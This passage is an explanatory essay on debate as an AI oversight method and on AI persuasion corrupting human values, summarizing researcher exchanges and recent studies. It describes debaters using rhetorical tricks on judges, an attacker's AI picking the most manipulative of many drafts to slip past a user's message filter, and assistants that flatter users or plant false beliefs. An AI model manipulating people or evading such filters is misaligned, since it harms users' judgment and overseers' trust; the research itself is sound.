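Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions people would want to ask have no known answers to compare with the human ones. Irving offered two options. If larger teams with more expertise and time give more accurate answers, researchers can compare those with the ordinary answers to roughly estimate ε, provided they know μ. Otherwise, they can set ε based on what is competitive, raising it until the AI stops making progress on its task and then lowering it slightly. He said this second option "isn't amazing" but expected developers to set many safety parameters that way.

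The second option doesn't measure human error. If people are wrong about 5% of questions and the AI stops being useful when ε passes 2%, the developers will set ε just under 2%, and the guarantee won't apply.

Dai also offered an analogy, though he wasn't sure how relevant it was. It replaces the human with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which no real program can do in every case. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops, with μ spread evenly over all programs. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on this program, so Bob can overwrite all of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her answer without the oracle. This assumes that Bob sees the question before choosing what to overwrite. Alice would have the same trouble with a hard moral question if only a few human judgments bear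 on it.

In the thread under the safety case, Irving and Dai discussed whether philosophy could make up for unreliable judges. Irving suggested turning parts of a subject into formal specifications. People would check these on familiar questions, and the debate could then use them in place of some human answers. Dai replied that philosophy moves too slowly for anyone to quickly become confident that a formalization is right. His examples were decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction that favours simple hypotheses. Both looked promising at first but turned out to have flaws.

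Irving counted the same two examples as successes because they are useful within a limited domain, as Newtonian physics is. Dai objected that we can see these theories fail on some questions but can't formally describe where they hold. An AI that used Newtonian physics for every physics question could be disastrous, particularly if it had adversaries.

In Irving's optimistic case, people have theory A, while the AIs have discovered a better theory B that people cannot verify. People may still know the conditions under which they have tested A, and a debate can more easily show that a question falls outside those conditions than that B is true. Irving pointed out that physicists noticed the limits of Newton's theory long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. This caps capability, since the AIs know B but nobody can use it. He accepted that this approach fails if survival requires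 perfect solutions, for instance in a contest between AIs, but thought there was a fair chance of avoiding that situation.

The physics comparison seems weaker for values. Astronomers could find errors in Newton's theory by observing Mercury, and what they saw didn't depend on whether they found the theory persuasive. The nearest equivalent in ethics is a thought experiment in which a theory gives an answer that people find unacceptable, and that reaction is itself a human judgment.

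Dai's deeper worry was that philosophy is path-dependent, because people who accept wrong ideas are then hard to talk out of them. He cited the split between the analytic and continental traditions and the confident disagreements among analytic philosophers. He hoped that people could still make progress if left to themselves, but thought the process was too fragile to withstand much outside pressure. Debate training applies such pressure because it rewards whatever persuades the judge. Irving said he was more optimistic than Dai but "not all confident". He said his protocol was meant for the case where the hard philosophy stays unsolved, so that people would notice this and could still use AI for other questions.

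A third commenter distinguished questions whose true answer is hard to find from questions that have no true answer, such as those in ethics and decision theory, where people can only weigh their intuitions against each other. The commenter argued that the first kind will arise in technical fields sooner than in philosophy, so debate needs a general solution to it anyway. The commenter sympathized with the fear that humanity might solve intent alignment, choose the wrong kind of moral deliberation and waste most of the future's value, but called this "totally orthogonal" to making debate work.

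That is a reasonable division of labour for a research team. It also implies that debate could work exactly as intended without solving Dai's problem. The two problems stay separate only as long as nobody asks the trained debaters for help with moral deliberation, which people would probably want to do.

### Experiments with human judges

Several recent experiments have tested how well debate works with fallible human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In others, an arrangement called consultancy, a single copy argued for one side, which was the true side about half the time.

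Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Sceptics gained as much from debate as the mainstream group, rising from 62.0% to 69.0%, but they also improved with a consultant, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant for them. When judges began a debate at least 70% sure of a wrong answer, they corrected it only a third of the time.

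Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger study with 507 participants in five conditions. They chose ten scientific topics that most people know little about, so that about half the participants would start with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is more likely to accept a false claim about American policy on supersonic passenger flights. Each participant read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

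Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. The judges had started below the 50% that guessing would give, and they finished only modestly above it. Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The same study's results are less encouraging for simulated judges, on which the safety case relies. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false beliefs, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% with the same instruction. In panels of copies of one model, a majority with the same false belief usually won the vote, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly help.

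In these two experiments, the debaters were not trying to exploit particular human weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when debaters do. They generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits, and in 64 of them one side used a rhetorical trick: presenting a favourable framing early, using fallacious arguments, using jargon or adding length. The trick sometimes helped the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes the side accusing an innocent suspect.

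Among 369 judges, the tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The study was too small to establish the effect of any single trick. Speaking order had a larger effect, with judges right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Only 30% of judges could tell which side had used a trick, and those judges were less likely to vote for that side.

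Liu and colleagues told the debaters which tricks to use, and kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge toward the debater and none away. So the result doesn't show how often training would produce such tricks. But training rewards whatever wins debates, and a debater trained over many rounds could find stronger tricks than the four in the study.

Judges may also lean towards an answer before a debate begins because they know that the AI chose it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and told them the answers were usually but not always right. After about twenty minutes of online research on each question, participants had on average become more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict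 it. The study did not test debate, where an opponent who points out evidence against the answer might help.

### Questions with no known answer

All four studies score people against an answer key. Carro and colleagues explain that the topics on which people hold the strongest beliefs, such as divisive political ones, often have no agreed answer. Researchers could still measure whether a debate on these topics changed someone's mind, but not whether the change was an improvement, so these results cannot be used to estimate ε for moral questions. The error rates of 30% to 40% also do not mean that ε must be that high for factual questions. The researchers picked hard questions, whereas a full debate would break a problem into much smaller ones before asking a human.

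The averages are also weak evidence about the worst case. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a fixed statement to defend, and note that their results do not cover debaters who are free to search for the claims people are worst at judging. Such a search would steer queries to the 10,000 wrong answers in the example above.

Julian Michael, who worked on several of the earlier debate experiments, explained the gap in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024). The usual test, called sandwiching, measures whether a non-expert with an AI's help can match an expert. Michael rejected the argument that, because a truthful AI could tell people the right thing to do, success on this test would be enough for alignment. For a question about what someone should want, the expert would have to be an ideal version of that person, who is not available for comparison.

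Michael suggested an experiment in which an AI helps someone reflect on what they want, and the person then looks back and says whether their new view is better. When asked how anyone would know, he granted that an AI could manipulate the person into saying yes, but he hoped researchers could identify the conditions in which the person would be right. That would require a way to tell manipulation from useful information, and Dai had said in 2018 that nobody had one.

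## The case of assistants that serve many users

Dai thinks both of his problems are at their worst in a world where millions of people own AIs that sincerely try to help them, whether those AIs were trained through amplification, debate or something else. Each AI answers to an ordinary user rather than a trained overseer, and many users would gain if other people's values changed. Dai wrote about human safety partly in reply to people who hoped that such a world would turn out well.

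### Five routes to a good future

Dai described that hope in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, posted in February 2019. The premise is that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. Dai knew of five ways to get them:

1. People solve the important problems in advance and program the answers into an AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into an AI.
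3. An AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans or consults simulated humans.
4. Humanity halts technological progress after building AI but before colonizing space, and spends thousands or millions of years thinking.
5. AIs are corrigible to their users. Some users care about philosophy, and their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have found the answers.

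The fifth route works only if enough users care and if ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime. The AIs must also protect their users' values, not just their lives. If a user accepts a wrong but persuasive argument in the second year, a corrigible AI will later use that user's share for the wrong thing. Dai concluded that human safety problems, competition and poor coordination make it hard to follow any of the five routes without something going wrong.

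One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had listed only the routes he and others had found, and that if every plausible approach looks difficult, that is some evidence the problem is hard. Another asked whether a fairly good future might need much less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai saw a significant chance of that but thought it unwise to rely on luck.

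### Whether careful users are enough

Shah had planned to tell his newsletter's readers that he was most optimistic about the fifth route. He thought people who care about philosophy would also think about value drift, since many already do. If they told their AIs about this concern and were cautious enough, a corrigible AI would take care not to corrupt them. He was much less sure about deliberate corruption, which he saw as a matter of incentives and therefore of policy.

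Dai doubted that users would be so careful. Companies compete for customers, so an AI will tend to do what its user asks, including things a cautious person would refuse. The companies could agree to withhold risky options, but someone might leak or reinvent the technology. The agreement would also give the companies enough power to corrupt them too. Shah replied that he hoped the overseers would keep most of the power and governance would stop users from seriously harming anyone but themselves.

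Dai also returned to his point that an AI's questions can corrupt even a cautious user. An AI that asks a lonely user whether it should act as a romantic partner has already changed what that user is considering. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back dangerous questions while helping the user build a theory of value corruption. This seems reasonable for one person with plenty of time, but a user who waits may fall behind those who don't.

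Such a theory would also be philosophy, and Dai expected AI to speed up technology more than philosophy. Engineers can test a design by building it, so they can use machine learning aggressively in technical fields without making large errors. Philosophers have no comparable test, and companies earn more from technical skill than from philosophical skill. Shah questioned whether AI would widen the gap, because people are only just capable of philosophy, which may leave more room for improvement, and because an AI can learn from the large amount of philosophical writing online.

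Dai granted that AIs might pick up philosophical ability as mysteriously as humans did. But he asked how anyone who hadn't solved metaphilosophy would know whether an AI was helping them or leading them astray, and Shah called this a strong argument. Shah admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism and removed it from the newsletter. His best evidence was that philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than new technology has damaged people's values. But he pointed out that if our ancestors' values had become corrupted, we would have inherited them and would not see them as corrupt.

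### Copying the strategies of unaligned AIs

Christiano considered the competitive side of the problem in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose unaligned AIs control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, split equally among 99 groups. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the unaligned AIs, then by symmetry each should end up with about 1% of the influence over the future, leaving humans with about 99% in total.

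This depends on the assumption in the title, that a group of humans can copy any strategy available to an unaligned AI of similar size and gain a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. If an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips gets rich by running factories, people with aligned AIs can run factories too and decide later what to do with the money.

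Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and two of them involve persuasion. In the first, an AI that serves "whatever Paul wants" has a weakness that the paperclip AI lacks, because an attacker can redirect it by changing what Paul wants. Paul could avoid this by talking to people only under strict controls, but he may find that too great a sacrifice. In the second, some values are easier to spread than others. If an AI can find an argument that converts people to maximizing the complexity of the universe, and no equally effective argument exists for subtler values, most people have no strategy to copy. If a third of the humans converted, the share working for anything else would fall from 99% to 66% without anyone losing property.

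Christiano credited Dai with emphasizing this second failure. He concluded that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to use as a starting point, while treating the failures as separate problems.

Dai thought this was too generous, because a corrigible AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than an AI that knows its goal and pursues it directly, especially when rivals exploit those mistakes. One likely mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve of copying it. Christiano answered that the AI would follow what the user would want on reflection, for example to gain flexible influence and stay in control of it, rather than a narrow instruction such as starting a car company. That makes the AI more competitive, but it then has to predict what the user would want on reflection, and it needs some way to tell genuine reflection from the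 effects of manipulation.

### Letting AIs compete while people think

In 2021 Christiano proposed a broader goal of decoupling deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes working out what we want, learning from each other and settling disagreements, while competition includes making money, campaigning and fighting wars. The two are hard to separate at present because decades of competing change who people are.

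Aligned AIs might separate deliberation from competition. In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob leave the competing to their AIs, which earn money, fight if necessary and keep Alice and Bob safe. Alice and Bob take as long as they like to decide what they want, and then tell their AIs how to use the influence they have gained. This doesn't require everyone to stop competing, as a general pause would.

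Persuasion doesn't fall clearly on either side. Alice and Bob need to talk because each knows things the other doesn't, but each also has a motive to mislead the other. Christiano said that intent alignment doesn't solve this problem and that he had no clean answer. He credited Dai for much of his thinking about it. Alice and Bob could deliberate apart for a long time, but one of them might become hostile before they meet again. They could agree not to manipulate each other, but they would need to define manipulation first.

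Dai also questioned whether people deliberate well when nothing forces them to. Modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because Europeans conquered other societies, or because other societies adopted the standards to avoid conquest or match Europe's living standards. Without that pressure, standards of reasoning might drift as fashions in clothing do, because people partly choose their beliefs to show which group they belong to. Christiano himself found it a little frightening to remove competition, since it currently weeds out some very bad ways of thinking.

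Dai expected failures of deliberation to destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He saw little empirical support for widespread, permanent backsliding, and noted that theft and violence, which decoupling is supposed to prevent, play a large part in many of the scenarios where societies do slide back.

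Dai replied that nobody can observe permanent backsliding in advance, but that he could already see severe backsliding. People close to him had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen, and he could not talk them out of it. One of them, whom he had trusted with much of his money, now feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a COVID-19 vaccine. These cases show that sensible people can adopt bad ideas quickly, but not how many would still hold them after a century of safety and leisure, which is what the two estimates depend on.

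Christiano's larger worry was that people might make a bad view permanent before they had time to abandon it. He favoured restricting some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible, even though this would be paternalistic.

### A filter for manipulative messages

In another discussion, Christiano imagined that automated systems would read most of his messages before he did and tell him what effect each was meant to have. Dai asked how this would work against a patient attacker. In his example, Dai tells his own AI to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopts some ideology and spreads it to his friends. Each message would look like part of an ordinary conversation about ethics.

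Dai guessed that the filter would predict what an uncorrupted Dai might say and flag anything unusual. But people who are thinking honestly sometimes change their minds in surprising ways. Dai's AI might then warn him that Christiano's AI would flag a new idea, and he might keep it to himself. Moral progress would depend on what the filters predict. If the filters were wrong, people would struggle to work together to fix them, because a proposed improvement could itself be an attack.

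Christiano preferred to judge the message by its effects. If an attacker's AI can predict that a message will mislead him, his own equally capable AI should be able to predict it too. Let J be the conclusion he would reach after ideal deliberation, J′ the conclusion he actually reaches, and J″ his AI's best guess at J after seeing J′. If his AI has all the attacker's information, the attacker can't predict which way the message will push J″. Suppose the message raises his confidence in a claim from 50% to 80%, and his AI can tell that it would have done so whether or not the claim was true. The increase is then no evidence for the claim, so the AI leaves its own estimate at 50%.

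This protects the AI's decisions even if Christiano has fallen for the message. He acknowledged that real cases are harder. Nobody has defined ideal deliberation, a corrigible AI doesn't treat its user's views merely as evidence, and attackers may know things about other people that the defender doesn't.

Suppose honest messages change someone's confidence in an ideology at random, following a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. If an attacker's AI drafts 20 versions of each message and sends the most effective one, each message sent moves the target about 1.9 points on average, and 30 of them move the target about 56 points. Thirty honest messages would usually leave the target within six points of where they started, so a filter could detect the drift. But a friend with good reasons for the same view would also cause a steady drift. The filter would have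 difficulty telling the two apart because it has no access to the 19 drafts the attacker discarded for each message.

Christiano thought this problem would arise only when the right answer depends on something that other people know but he and his AI don't. The attack Dai describes instead uses a philosophical error that neither the target nor the target's AI can detect. Another researcher suggested that an AI could point out when a message looked one-sided and offer counterarguments. Dai answered that bad counterarguments persuade people too, and that friends might stop sending each other ideas for fear of what the other person's AI would say.

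In the end Christiano planned to postpone most moral deliberation until the dangerous period was over. He was more worried that people would keep arguing online in the meantime and tell their AIs not to protect them.

### What AI persuasion does to opinions

The drafting attack now exists in a basic form. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This was part of three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that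 had no persuasive conversation.

Choosing among drafts added 2.3 points to the effect of the open models in the second experiment, but only 0.6 points on average to the effect of commercial models. Both gains are small compared with the one calculated above, perhaps because the drafts were similar or the predictions imperfect. Adding personal information about the participant raised the effect by less than half a point. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect more, from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

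Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. A more recent paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), reports that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

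People can change their opinions without their values being corrupted. Someone who cares about safe streets may come to support more cameras after hearing a crime statistic. If the statistic is true, they have learned something, and if it is false, they would probably change their mind again on finding out. They care about safe streets in either case. The experiments are consistent with this, since facts persuaded people better than appeals that recast an issue in moral terms. Those appeals also did worse than arguments produced by a plain instruction to be persuasive.

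The false claims come closer to Dai's concern. With the most persuasive methods, about 30% of the models' checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. People who accepted a policy because of those claims might well reject it on reflection. But telling one model to invent facts didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. The participants had no AI of their own to check the claims, which leaves Christiano's proposed defence untested.

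### What happens in ordinary use

The most direct evidence for accidental corruption comes from assistants that people already use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. They used AI classifiers to protect users' privacy, and more than 95% of the classifiers' ratings on a test set fell within one severity level of a human's.

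Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each kind appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked whether they were good people or let the assistant decide who in their lives was "toxic". Others sent messages the assistant had written for them and later regretted it.

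These figures mostly measure what could happen. When Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that it had happened, they found that users had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment. They treat all these figures as probable lower bounds, because many people who regret following an assistant's advice never return to say so.

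A search for regret would miss the most complete cases of value corruption. A user who writes "it wasn't me" about a message still has the values that the message violated, but someone whose values have changed has nothing to regret, at least until they reflect carefully. The result of zero is therefore very weak evidence that such corruption is rare.

The findings on approval matter more for Dai's argument. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that the classifiers flagged as moderate or severe. A model that Anthropic's researchers trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes chose the more disempowering reply. Dai warned in 2018 that an AI could damage its users' values just by moving towards whatever they rate highly. The thumbs-up data suggest that ratings do sometimes favour conversations that could cause such damage, and that it isn't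 safe to assume other users are as cautious as Shah's.

### Are the problems still neglected?

Early in 2019, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo listed six separate reasons to think AI safety important. One was the "human safety problem", which he credited mainly to Dai. Ngo argued that nobody is safe enough to hold absolute power, and that a mind running for a billion years would probably drift towards values its original owner would reject. He thought committees and democracies might do better, but doubted that any known institution would stay reliable for so long. Dai first wrote the argument from philosophical difficulty as a comment on this list.

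Ngo later added a note saying he no longer really thought of the human safety problem as an AI safety problem. That is a judgment about which field the problem belongs to, and it could be just as serious in another field. Still, the judgment may have left fewer people working on it. In 2021 Christiano rated the potential loss of value from humanity's bad deliberation as comparable in importance to AI alignment, and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment.

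The researcher who suggested offering counterarguments thought alignment was about 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to be an existential problem, because a catastrophe from persuasion requires several uncertain steps. Dai put the ratio between one and five.

Researchers now study persuasion and dependence on a large scale, so those topics are less neglected than they were in 2018. They have given much less attention to which changes in values a person would accept on reflection.

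In November 2025, Dai gave a general reason for working on such problems. Some safety problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and politicians can understand them, and these leaders are unlikely to allow an AI's release until someone has solved them. Others are illegible, and leaders may approve a release without noticing that these problems remain unsolved. Solving a legible problem can therefore do harm, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai concluded that making illegible problems easier to understand is the most valuable work, even more valuable than trying to solve them directly.

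The main objection is that leaders don't wait for legible problems to be solved either. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release their systems regardless, solving a legible problem is useful and doesn't make release happen sooner. But the objection also weakens Dai's remedy, since explaining value corruption to leaders would not make them wait for a solution. Dai's reasoning is strongest for leaders who would stop for a danger they understood, and the commenters doubted that many such leaders exist.
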